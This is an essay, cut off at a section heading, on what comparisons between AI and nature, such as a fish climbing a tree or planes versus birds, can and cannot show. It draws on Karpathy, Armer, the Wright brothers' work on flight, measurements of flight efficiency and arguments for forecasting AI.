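# Analogies between artificial and natural intelligence: what the fish-and-tree and plane-and-bird comparisons show

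## The comparisons and the four claims they are used to support

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to something in nature, or to another machine that does what some animal does. They say, for example, that nobody should judge a fish by how it climbs a tree, or that planes fly without flapping their wings. These comparisons tend to come up just after someone has named something that AI does badly or in an unnatural way. Today the AI they mean is mostly a language model, such as those that ChatGPT and Claude run on. Developers train a language model to predict text, using a vast amount of human writing, and then train it further to answer questions, reason and act.

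In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an early OpenAI researcher, responded to an interview with Richard Sutton, who works on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton wants AI to learn as animals do, by acting in the world and seeing what happens, and thinks that if we understood a squirrel we would be nearly done. Karpathy doubts that animals show such learning is possible from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It cannot have learned that by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill in advance. AI companies are not going to rerun evolution, but training on the internet gives a model a crude substitute for what the zebra inherits. Karpathy wrote that the result is less like an animal than like a ghost, a statistical distillation of human documents.

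Further training might make the ghosts more animal-like. Karpathy also thought it possible that they would diverge further and stay permanently unlike animals, but still change the world. Ghosts would then be to animals as planes are to birds, which he wrote as "ghosts:animals :: planes:birds". Later that month he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he was wary of analogies to animals in general, because brains came from a process that nobody in AI is running.

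### Where the comparisons come from

The fish comparison is the more recent of the two. It usually says that everyone is a genius, but a fish judged by its ability to climb a tree will spend its life believing it is stupid. Barry Popik, who traces the history of sayings, found no evidence that Einstein said it, although posters credit him. The earliest printing Popik found is in Matthew Kelly's self-help book *The Rhythm of Life* (2004), which already credits Einstein, and a web forum user posted a version on 22 January of the same year.

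The saying has precursors in stories about a school for animals, which go back to the 1890s. George Reavis, superintendent of the Cincinnati Public Schools, wrote a well-known one, "The Animal School", in 1940. In it, every animal must take every subject, so the teachers make the duck practise running and the rabbit practise swimming, and the school aims for average results in everything. A publisher reissued the fable in 1999, and Popik thinks it may have influenced the fake quotation.

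The fish comparison began as an argument about schooling. Reavis was complaining about what schools choose to teach, and the saying is about a pupil's self-belief. Neither concern has much of a counterpart when an engineer wants to know what a machine cannot do.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), one of the founding papers of the field, proposes replacing the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The questions are typed because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He wrote that "the conditions of our game make these disabilities irrelevant". He used the aeroplane as an example of an unfair contest, not to compare its flight with a bird's.

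Turing's imitation game is still not neutral, because the machine has to pass for a person, weaknesses included. In one of his sample exchanges, the answerer takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. A machine that replied correctly and at once would reveal that it was a machine. Turing considered it a strong objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a human.

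The submarine comparison comes from Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist. In *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address of November 1984, he remarked that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. He was calling the question idle, and was if anything sceptical about what the machines would deliver. The remark appears in a passage on how the fathers of computing had confused everybody, which also makes fun of John von Neumann for comparing computers with brains. Much of the talk then attacks the "dogma" that whatever people can do, machines can do better and cheaper. People now quote the remark in defence of AI, to argue that what a machine can do matters more than what we call it. Van Tuyl (2012) translated a later essay on the same image as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*.

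Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had by then developed the comparison more fully than any of them. Ptak (2011) reproduced a computing bibliography that lists Armer's essay, *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, as a RAND paper of 30 September 1960 and again in the magazine *Datamation* for March 1963. Armer wanted people to be more tolerant of research on machine intelligence. He proposed treating thinking as a continuum with many dimensions. If thinking is all or nothing, each failure of a computer looks like proof that it does not think.

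Armer's illustration was transport. A jet, a ship, a jeep and a person on foot all get from one place to another. The jet is the fastest and the ship carries the most, but neither is any use on a dirt track, where the jeep does well, and the walker can go on where the jeep gets stuck. Which of them is best at transport? There is no answer until somebody says what the trip is for. Thinking, on this picture, works the same way. A computer can be far ahead of people along one dimension and far behind along another, and the useful thing to ask is how far it has got along each. (The jeep is only an illustration, of course. It takes a formal argument to show when a single scale can or cannot rank such things.)

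Armer also replied to a critic of the chess programs of the day by asking whether the Wright brothers' plane could be said not to fly because it could not land in a tree. The joke is fair as far as it goes. Birds land in trees, but flying doesn't require it, and someone who demands it has confused the ability with one animal's way of having it. However, the joke doesn't establish which sort of shortcoming the chess programs had. The critic was wrong if they lacked something like landing in a tree, but had a point if they lacked something more like staying in the air, and finding out which would require looking at chess itself.

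H. H. Campaigne also compared thinking machines to flight in *Time Is*, written at the US National Security Agency in the 1960s. He called the development of flying "a useful analogy" and recalled that people had dreamed for centuries of imitating birds, and that Leonardo da Vinci had drawn linkages to work a wing.

### Four claims

People use these remarks to support four different claims, and often move from one to another without noticing. Two terms help in stating the claims. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. An ability profile is the full set of an agent's scores on different tasks, rather than their average. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives an example of a profile. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten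 domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. The models of the time did well in domains that rely on knowledge but had severe deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories, a difference that an average score would have hidden.

The claims are these:

- The normality claim is that any capable agent will be strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that we should expect uneven ability in AI. Someone might say that a model which writes good programs and forgets last week's conversation is uneven in the way that everything is.
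- The different-means claim is that a machine can achieve what a natural system achieves without working in the same way. A model might solve physics problems correctly although it learned its physics from text and has never dropped a ball.
- The fair-test claim is that a given failure should not count against a system, because the test does not suit it. Perhaps a model failed a puzzle made of coloured squares because it could not read the picture, and would have solved the same puzzle in words.
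- A progress claim is any claim about how far AI has come, or how far or fast it will go, that rests on a comparison with nature or with another technology. "Planes left birds behind within a few decades, so AI will soon leave us behind" is one.

The fish comparison can support any of the four claims. Karpathy's November 2025 post *The space of minds* gives a well-known failure, counting the r's in "strawberry", as the kind of task that language models could not handle out of the box. Someone might reply that you wouldn't judge a fish by how it climbs. The reply may mean that every creature is bad at something, and this one is bad at counting letters. It may mean that the model could get the count right another way, by writing a short program, as a fish crosses a lake without legs. It may mean that letters are to the model what trees are to the fish, so the test was a poor one. Or it may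 mean that a miscount doesn't show how close AI is to doing an accountant's job. A pessimist can also use the comparison to argue that a model won't gain a missing ability by improving the ones it has, just as a fish won't climb a tree by swimming better.

One of these claims can easily be true when another is not. A miscount could be quite normal and still make a system less suitable for proofreading. A model could reach the right answer by unfamiliar means on every item of a fair test, and that alone would not show how soon the next model will arrive. In the Patel interview, Karpathy guessed that it would take about a decade to get AI agents working properly. He based this on some 15 years of watching people in the field make predictions and seeing how they turned out, not on a comparison with planes or birds.

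Researchers defend some of these claims without the slogans. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, told Axios in *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) that intelligence "is not a one-dimensional quantity" and that people, fish, insects and bacteria are all intelligent along different axes. This is the same idea as Armer's continuum, with animals in place of jeeps, and it supports the normality claim.

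But the unevenness of AI may be more surprising than that of a fish that can swim but not climb. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject the idea that intelligence runs along a single line from less to more. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one domain, and to make errors that few people would make. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, while AI tools do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on others much like them. The unevenness of an AI system's abilities, usually measured against the human profile, is commonly called jaggedness.

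Karpathy goes further and thinks that animals are under pressure to be *less* jagged than language models. He argues that an animal living among rivals and dangers faces many tasks at once and dies if it fails at any of them, whereas nothing dies when a model miscounts letters. This is too strong, because only the tasks an animal actually meets can kill it, and a trout's inability to climb does it no harm. Even so, the corrected argument is a problem for anyone who uses the fish comparison to excuse a language model's failures, because spelling seems to be well within the range of tasks a model meets, while climbing is outside a fish's way of life.

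*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) supports the fair-test claim with the fish saying, which it correctly labels apocryphal, to argue against judging models by generalized capabilities. It imagines a "wrassebot", an artificial version of the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that lives by eating parasites off larger fish. The wrassebot would be ready for use once it dealt with the larger fish as shrewdly as the real wrasse does, and nobody would need to check that it could translate or do school mathematics. That seems right for a wrassebot, but less obviously right for a system whose makers offer it for nearly everything, because it is hard to name a task that is irrelevant to it.

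*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) takes the stricter position that a model's scores on exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires are not strong evidence of human-like traits, because nobody has shown that these tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. If human tests do not suit language models, as the fish comparison is used to argue, a model's good scores are as doubtful as its bad ones. The article whose bibliography Ptak reproduced made a related argument in the 1960s. It said that footraces do not allow bicycles because a cyclist would win any Olympic footrace, and that a ban on mechanical aids in chess would be a sign that computers were making progress.

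### How an argument from analogy works

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in relations, meaning that the same system of relations holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The fact that computers have no fins is therefore no objection to comparing them with fish. An argument from analogy adds an inference, though its conclusion never follows with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The source is the familiar case, such as fish or birds, and the target is the case one wants to know about, here AI systems.

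In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is what we know about the source but not yet about the target, and the argument's conclusion has to come from it. The three terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Thomas Reid, for example, argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Those similarities are the positive analogy. Life was part of the neutral analogy because no one knew whether the other planets had it, and for the most part we still don't know.

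The number of similarities an argument from analogy lists does not determine how strong it is. The encyclopedia gives an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but the shared logical properties give us no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

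Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. This requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. His prediction was good even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth.

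Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps Hesse's idea but states it more loosely, as two conditions. The first, which he calls prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. The connection can be a cause, a proof or something else, as long as one can state it explicitly. The second, the potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. Assessing an analogy therefore starts with why the inferred feature holds in the source, and then considers whether the same reason could apply in the target.

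Here is the plane in Hesse's columns, with Karpathy's ghosts as the target.

| | Flight (source) | Intelligence (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Evolution produced flying animals long before engineers built planes | Evolution produced intelligent animals long before engineers built language models |
| Positive analogy | Planes differ from birds in material and source of power | Language models differ from brains in material and in how they learn |
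| Negative analogy | Nobody made a plane out of records of birds flying | Developers make language models out of records of people writing |
| Negative analogy | Anyone can see whether a plane is in the air | People disagree about what would count as intelligence |
| Neutral analogy | Planes fly without flapping | Can language models be generally intelligent without working as animals do? |

The plane-and-bird comparison has a clear prior association, which explains why a plane can fly without flapping. A bird's flapping both holds it up and drives it forward, while a plane has a fixed wing to hold it up and an engine to drive it forward. This works because lift depends on air moving past the wing, regardless of what set the wing moving. The connection holds however much or little the builders of planes learned from birds.

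It is harder to say whether the point about planes and birds also applies to intelligence. It does for some tasks, since a pocket calculator adds correctly without doing anything that a brain does. But for intelligence in general, there is no agreed counterpart to the theory of lift. Such a theory would show which features of an animal mind any intelligent system needs in some form, as any flying machine needs a wing, and which it can do without, as a plane does without flapping. Sutton thinks that learning from experience is necessary, while Karpathy suspects that a system can get a long way without it, and the comparison with planes doesn't settle the disagreement. It is also unclear which view the human text in the negative analogy supports, since a model trained on people's writing may have picked up some of the necessary features without anyone knowing which ones.

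The plane works better as a counterexample than as a prediction. It refutes the claim that a machine must work like an animal to match it, and this requires no feature-by-feature comparison. For the claim that language models *will* match us by other means, the plane shows only that the idea is worth considering. The encyclopedia recognises this modest use of analogy as legitimate, and Karpathy claims no more than this when he says "it's possible".

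In the fish comparison, a fish's failure to climb a tree shows nothing about its intelligence, because it has no limbs to climb with and would do equally badly whether it was brilliant or stupid. For the same reasoning to apply to a language model, something about the model has to correspond to the missing limbs. When a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", a plausible candidate is that it takes in text in chunks, often several letters long, rather than letter by letter. It is much harder to find an equivalent when a model loses its way in a long argument written in plain prose that it can read perfectly well.

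This step is easy to miss in the saying because its example is a fish, and everyone already knows that climbing is the wrong test for a fish. If a squirrel failed the same test, the failure would be very informative. So before the comparison can excuse a model's failure, somebody has to show, by experimenting on the model, that it is more like the fish than the squirrel on the task in question.

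## The history and measurement of flight

Many students of AI encounter the plane-and-bird comparison in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. In its opening section, *What Is AI?*, they explain that AI researchers have put little effort into passing Turing's test because they thought it more important to study the principles underlying intelligence. Russell and Norvig cite flight as a precedent, writing that the quest for "artificial flight" succeeded when engineers and inventors stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that aeronautics textbooks do not describe the field's goal as making machines that "fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other ...".

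The pigeon joke is about goals, so it holds however the aeroplane was invented, but the sentence before it makes a historical claim. Earlier editions of the book named the Wright brothers among those who stopped imitating birds. This is easy to check because the brothers left a great many letters, and Wilbur's mention buzzards often.

### What the early aviators took from birds

The textbook is right about flapping machines, which failed for centuries. Leonardo sketched several, most of them powered by the pilot's muscles. Harvey, de Croon and colleagues note in *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* (2023) that his designs could not have flown. A human-powered ornithopter (a flapping-wing aircraft) first flew straight and level only in this century, with a wingspan of 32 metres.

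The trouble with flapping is largely one of size. As wings get bigger, the air flows around them differently, and the forces on a flapping mechanism grow until it becomes impractical. Small flapping machines do work, and may need less power than a fixed-wing plane of the same size. Engineers dropped flapping because they wanted machines big enough to carry people. Orville and Wilbur Wright had met a similar problem as boys. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recall making larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and finding that the larger ones flew worse. They did not yet know that doubling a machine's length multiplies the power it needs by eight.

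Sir George Cayley, who invented the fixed-wing glider, wrote in his notebooks in the 1790s about how caterpillars, herons and sea lions move. Historians usually credit him with separating lift from thrust, which lets a plane fly without flapping. Most planes also have small separate surfaces for control, while birds use the same wings for all three jobs. This separation was the biggest break with birds in aircraft design, and Harvey and colleagues think it set the direction of the field for the next century.

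Otto Lilienthal, who built the first successful hang glider, spent years with his brother Gustav trying to reproduce the flight of storks. His book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* was the first to print the standard equation for the lift coefficient, which measures how much lift a wing shape gives. Some of the aerodynamics that Russell and Norvig contrast with imitating birds therefore came from a book about birds. Lilienthal later imitated birds more closely by adding flapping wings, which turned out to be a distraction. He died in 1896 after losing control of a glider.

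Lilienthal's death drew the Wrights into the subject. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, explaining why he thought Lilienthal had failed. Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and he balanced by shifting his weight, while birds used "more positive and energetic methods". When a gust tipped a buzzard over, it seemed to twist one wing tip up and the other down, becoming "an animated windmill" that rolled itself level. Wilbur planned a glider that would use the same principle, known as wing warping, which the brothers later patented.

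Wilbur kept watching birds after he began building. He told Chanute that at least a hundred buzzards, eagles, ospreys and hawks lived within half a mile of the camp at Kitty Hawk. In his notebook, *Observations on Soaring* (1900), he wrote that the buzzard, which holds its wings in a shallow V, had more trouble in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. Nearly every prominent flying machine of the time used the V for balance, but the Wrights arched their wings the other way.

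Orville later denied that the idea for wing warping came from watching buzzards. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) reports him saying that he could think of nothing original the brothers had learned by watching birds. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, where you see the trick only once you know what to look for. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) takes a middle position, reporting that the brothers confirmed the idea by watching vultures. In another story, Wilbur was idly twisting a cardboard box in the bicycle shop when he saw how to twist a pair of wings.

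The letter of 1900 is probably the best evidence, because Wilbur wrote it years before the patent lawsuits gave anyone a reason to care where the idea came from. It shows that he had studied how buzzards balance and meant his glider to balance the same way. It doesn't show whether the buzzards or the box came first, and the box may well have supplied the mechanism for a principle he already had.

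Wing warping alone was not enough to control a glider. When the Wright brothers warped the wings of their 1901 glider in free flight, the wing at the steeper angle sank instead of rising, because it met more resistance, slowed down and lost more lift than the angle had added. A fixed upright fin at the back made the problem worse. The brothers solved it with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping. Buzzards have no upright rudder, so the brothers could not have copied this solution from them.

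The 1901 glider also lifted far less than the published tables of air pressure predicted. The Wrights found that recognised authorities differed by 50 per cent on even the simplest measurement, the force of a steady wind on a flat plate facing it. They built two testing machines and tested nearly 50 small surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. They nearly threw out one odd result, that a square plate got more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45. If it was right, a weather vane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other would swing away from the wind instead of settling into it, and the vane they built did so.

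Their tables then made the wings easy to design. The propeller has no counterpart in birds, and the brothers had hoped to borrow a theory of it from marine engineers, who turned out to have only rules of thumb. They decided that a propeller was a wing travelling in a spiral, argued about it for months, and used their own tables to design one. It turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their rivals Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley had managed.

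So "stopped imitating birds" is about half right. The brothers studied birds to understand balance, and relied on measurement for most of the rest. The computer scientist Ken Ford put it better in an abstract from Auburn University (2019): the Wrights asked about lift, stability and turning, and left out flapping and feathers. He adds that the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, natural or artificial. Wilbur had made use of exactly that when he wrote to Chanute in March 1905 with a formula for the power that "any bird or flying machine" needs:

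P = wv / (ac)

Here w is weight, v is speed, a is the ratio of lift to drag, and c is the efficiency of propulsion, whether by propellers or wings. For a crow flying at 2,100 feet a minute, he took a = 8 and c = 0.75, which gives 350 foot-pounds a minute per pound of body weight. The comparison between planes and birds is a good one because the same equation covers both, with different values. Ford goes on to claim that the laws of thought apply in the same way to any reasoning agent, human or machine, but nobody can yet write an equation for those laws.

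Birds influenced aircraft design much less after 1903. The first planes still had high wings and landed tail down, as birds do, and The Engines of Our Ingenuity describes designers shedding such features "one feather at a time". Most later development came from engineering theory and experiment. By the 1930s, even mathematical work on flapping wings no longer referred to animals.

Overall, this history supports the different-means claim, and the propeller is the clearest case. It gives much less support to the claim that AI researchers can therefore ignore brains. Dileep George, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, wrote in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017) that, ironically, the idea that flight does not require flapping came from watching eagles soar.

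### Whether planes fly better than birds

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared birds and aircraft in the hope of learning how engineers do against evolution in general. One of its measures is transport efficiency, the mass a flier moves times the distance it moves it, divided by the energy it uses:

transport efficiency = mass × distance / energy

The unit is the kilogram-metre per joule (kg·m/J), and higher is better.

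*Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Ronny Fernandez, 2020) estimates the bird's efficiency as mass times distance per joule. An albatross averages 12 metres a second over the ground and burns about 50 joules a second in flight, so it travels 0.24 metres per joule. Adults weigh 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms, so their efficiency is 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J.

*Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020) uses a figure of 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre for the aircraft. At 44 million joules per kilogram, the plane needs 474 million joules to fly a kilometre, or travels about 0.0000021 metres per joule. Multiplying that distance by the plane's mass, which is 183,523 kilograms empty and up to 396,893 at take-off, gives between 0.39 and 0.83 kg·m/J. The albatross is between 1.7 and 7.7 times as efficient by this measure.

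*How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) found that the albatross, the most efficient animal it compared, flew more efficiently than the best machine, the 747. In October 2022, AI Impacts reversed that result by adding the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, which was more efficient than the albatross.

| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
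|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Zephyr's score is in a sense too high, because *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) counts only the energy in a single battery charge for a 26-day flight of 56,000 kilometres. According to Airbus, the plane runs entirely on sunlight and recharges its battery so that it can fly through the night. If it used a full charge every night, counting all 26 charges would lower the score to about 4.3 kg·m/J. Including the sunlight that drives the motors by day would lower it further.

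The albatross has a similar advantage, because AI Impacts left out the wind's energy as it left out the Zephyr's sunlight. Substituting Wilbur's formula into the definition of transport efficiency gives ac/g for level flight in still air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* takes an airliner's lift-to-drag ratio to be 20, which gives about 2 kg·m/J if the engines waste nothing. The 747 reaches between a fifth and two-fifths of that, about what one would expect given a jet engine's losses. Muscle turns at best about a quarter of its fuel into work, so an albatross in still air would need a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 55 to reach even its lowest score. No bird comes near that ratio, so the wind is supplying much of the energy.

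So the answer depends on which energy one counts and whether one counts mass. On distance alone, a joule takes a monarch butterfly tens of millions of times as far as it takes a 747, but that comparison is no help to anyone who needs to move a load. AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence. It picked the cases informally, and neither evolution nor Boeing was optimising for either measure.

Planes beat birds on speed, range and load. Fighter jets fly faster than sound, and airliners carry hundreds of people from New York to Singapore without stopping. But birds can land on branches, regrow lost feathers and reshape their wings in flight. UC Davis' *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight* describes most birds as able to switch between flying like an airliner and flying like a fighter jet. Birds also turn by dipping a whole wing, while a plane moves only a small flap. According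 to Kenneth Dial's research in the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*, this is one reason birds turn so much faster. Wilbur Wright called birds "the most perfectly trained gymnasts in the world" in a letter quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, and thought that people might never equal them. Drones have since matched some of birds' agility, and small ones with several rotors now fly inspections inside nuclear buildings.

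Asking whether a plane or a bird flies better is like asking Armer which vehicle is best at transport, because the answer depends on the task. A 747 is better for crossing the Pacific with 300 passengers, and a hawk is better for catching a rabbit in a wood. Flight fits the normality claim, since every flier in these comparisons is good at some things and poor at others. But planes cannot perch mainly because their buyers don't want them to. Flight is therefore a weaker reason to expect uneven abilities in AI than it seems, because people who buy AI systems often want the abilities that are missing.

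### What the machine is for

"Artificial Flight and Other Myths", a parody published by the webcomic Dresden Codak, makes fun of people who judge planes by the standards of birds. A learned bird defines true flight as "powered, feathered locomotion through the air through the use of flapping wings", which excludes bats and insects. A machine would achieve "Strong A.F." (artificial flight) by passing the Tern Test, which means convincing an average bird that it is a bird. The parody tells Russell and Norvig's pigeon joke from the bird's point of view. The bird defines flight by its own way of flying, so no other way can count. Anybody who defines intelligence by how brains work makes the same mistake.

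Alexey Guzey's *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), written partly by the early language model GPT-3, satirizes a different mistake, which is judging how much a machine will matter from a list of things it can't do. Such a list may be accurate and still be a poor guide. Guzey's narrator, who has been on a plane and was not impressed, points out that no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick. The narrator concludes that planes are nowhere near "general flight" and can't see how they could change war or travel.

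The parody is a fair criticism of arguments that rely only on a list of missing abilities. But planes changed the world by doing a few things that people badly wanted, and airlines didn't need the other abilities of birds. Human jobs usually combine several tasks. If a machine can do most of an accountant's work but can't be trusted to notice when a client's figures make no sense, someone still has to employ the accountant. Whether a missing ability matters depends on whether the job requires it, and the parody works because it uses examples where this is obvious. A machine can also take over a job without having the ability previously used to do it, as when the telegraph and radio replaced most messenger pigeons without flying.

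In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) call for more research that joins neuroscience to AI. They reject the often-repeated argument that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. More fundamentally, they object to the comparison itself, because aeronautics never aimed at "bird-level" flight, while a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human intelligence. They add that engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would do well to look closely at birds.

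The point about goals is strong, and it weakens the fair-test claim most. If the plan was to match people at everything, nobody can excuse a failure by saying that the ability was never part of the plan. *A Definition of AGI* sets such a goal by measuring models against a well-educated adult. Zador and colleagues are less convincing when they move from the goal to the method, because a machine can share an animal's goal and reach it by other means. Multi-rotor drones, for example, get through tight spaces by hovering, a method that owes little to birds.

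Perching is a case in between. Harvey and colleagues describe experiments in which hawks learned to swoop up to a perch along a path that keeps the stall, the moment when the wing stops lifting, as close to the perch as possible. They suggest using that as the training objective for a drone, which need not look like a hawk. Wilbur Wright took roughly the same approach to the buzzard, borrowing what the bird was trying to achieve without copying its feathers.

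George worries about builders choosing the wrong objective. In a comic strip in his commentary, a flight researcher who takes no inspiration from birds writes down a mathematical objective for flight, optimises it, and ends up with a catapult. A catapult does send things through the air, and is sometimes more useful than a plane. George's example from AI is a program that played the video game *Breakout* at a "human level". When his team changed something as minor as the brightness of the screen, the program played far worse, while people were unaffected.

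The catapult shows that a machine said to achieve the same end by different means may not be achieving the same end. A high score alone is not enough to establish that it is, and testing under changed conditions is a better check. Unlike a stone from a catapult, a plane can turn, fly into a headwind and land safely.

### Using flight to predict AI

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is the most careful attempt to draw a forecast from the history of flight. It imagines two people, Shorty and Longs, arguing in the late 1800s. Shorty thinks that engine power and weight are what matter, and that flying machines will follow within a few years once engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. Longs says that nobody knows what matters, because no one understands how birds soar for miles without flapping or steer without crashing.

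Their modern counterparts argue about AI. Shorty now thinks that the key variables are the size of a neural network (a program loosely modelled on brain cells, such as a language model) and how long it trains. Once a network matches the human brain in size and trains for the equivalent of a human lifetime, Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years at most. When Kokotajlo was writing, he estimated that the largest network was a thousandth the size of a brain. Longs replies that brains learn from far less data, and that we don't know why.

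Kokotajlo's assistant collected figures on old engines, and the resulting graph supports the argument made by the Shorty of the 1800s. The power-to-weight ratio of engines rose steadily, and the Wrights flew at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. He argues that with engines a hundred times as powerful, a crude design would have been enough.

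His second argument doesn't rely on the graph. Evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes, so the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence of how hard AI is to build. People who say AI is far off because it lacks some property of brains have to show both that AI needs the property and that researchers won't find it soon. AI Impacts' figures support his argument, since the Wright Flyer flew despite being about 50 times less efficient than an albatross. But an optimist also has to show that AI can do without the missing property, as the Wright Flyer did without an albatross's efficiency, and doesn't need it the way the plane needed wings.

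The argument from engines is weaker, and the Wrights would probably have disagreed with it. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Brothers' 1900 Kite and Glider Experiments*, they concluded from their reading that others had failed because pilots could not balance and control the craft. They considered propulsion a minor problem by comparison, or one already solved. "It is possible to fly without motors, but not without knowledge & skill," Wilbur told Chanute. Maxim had relied on power and gave up after spending $100,000. Langley's full-sized machine failed twice in 1903 because its wings collapsed, which a better engine would not have prevented.

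Kokotajlo answers that control turned out not to be very difficult. That was true for the Wright brothers, who were unusually good experimenters and worked on it for several years. But we know this only because they succeeded. In 1895 nobody could have said which obstacle would be overcome first, and nobody can say that about AI's obstacles now. Kokotajlo also knew how flight had turned out when he chose his variable, although he guessed the variable before collecting the data. The progress claim rests on this single case, which he calls weak evidence. He would like to see a study of other cases where people tried to build something that nature had already made, and he thinks that if flight proved typical, that would be strong evidence for a short wait.

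Another objection is that flight and intelligence are different kinds of problem. Soumya Banerjee mostly favours the comparison in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025), but grants that it may mislead, because flight follows physical laws that we understand well, while intelligence involves goals, values and contexts. This is true today, but it overstates how well people understood flight in the 1890s. Theoretical aerodynamics existed long before the aeroplane, but according to Flying magazine, no one had connected it with practical flight. The Wrights started with complete faith in the published science and came to think that everyone had been "groping in the dark".

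The Wrights could test parts of the problem on the ground. They measured small model wings in a stream of air, then confirmed in nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902 that the results held for a full-sized glider carrying a man. Benchmarks are meant to serve the same purpose in AI, but people disagree about how well their results carry over to real work, and there is no theory for predicting when they should.

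The Wrights also knew what would count as success. They claimed their 12-second flight as the first because the machine had carried a man, raised itself by its own power, flown level without losing speed, and landed without being wrecked. A catapult fails nearly all of these conditions, and a glider fails the condition that the machine raise itself by its own power.

Even so, newspapermen in Dayton took little interest when they heard in 1904 that the Wright brothers were making flights of several minutes. Airships had stayed up longer, and the newspapermen saw no essential difference. For years the Smithsonian displayed Langley's machine as the first man-carrying aeroplane capable of sustained free flight, after a rival of the Wrights had rebuilt it with changes and managed to get it into the air. Callander writes that Orville was so angry that he sent the original Flyer to a museum in Britain.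 People quarreled over credit and over what was news, but hardly anyone disputed what a machine had to do to fly. There is no such agreement about what a machine has to do to be intelligent.

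## Experiments on the abilities of different animals

Comparative psychologists use experiments to find out how species differ in learning and thinking, and they have argued about what counts as intelligence for longer than AI researchers have. Some species do have special strengths, but these are hard to establish, and a few famous differences between species have shrunk when researchers re-examined them. This matters for the fish saying, which depends on the assumption that every species has its own strengths and that these are easy to see.

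### Ranking animals on a ladder

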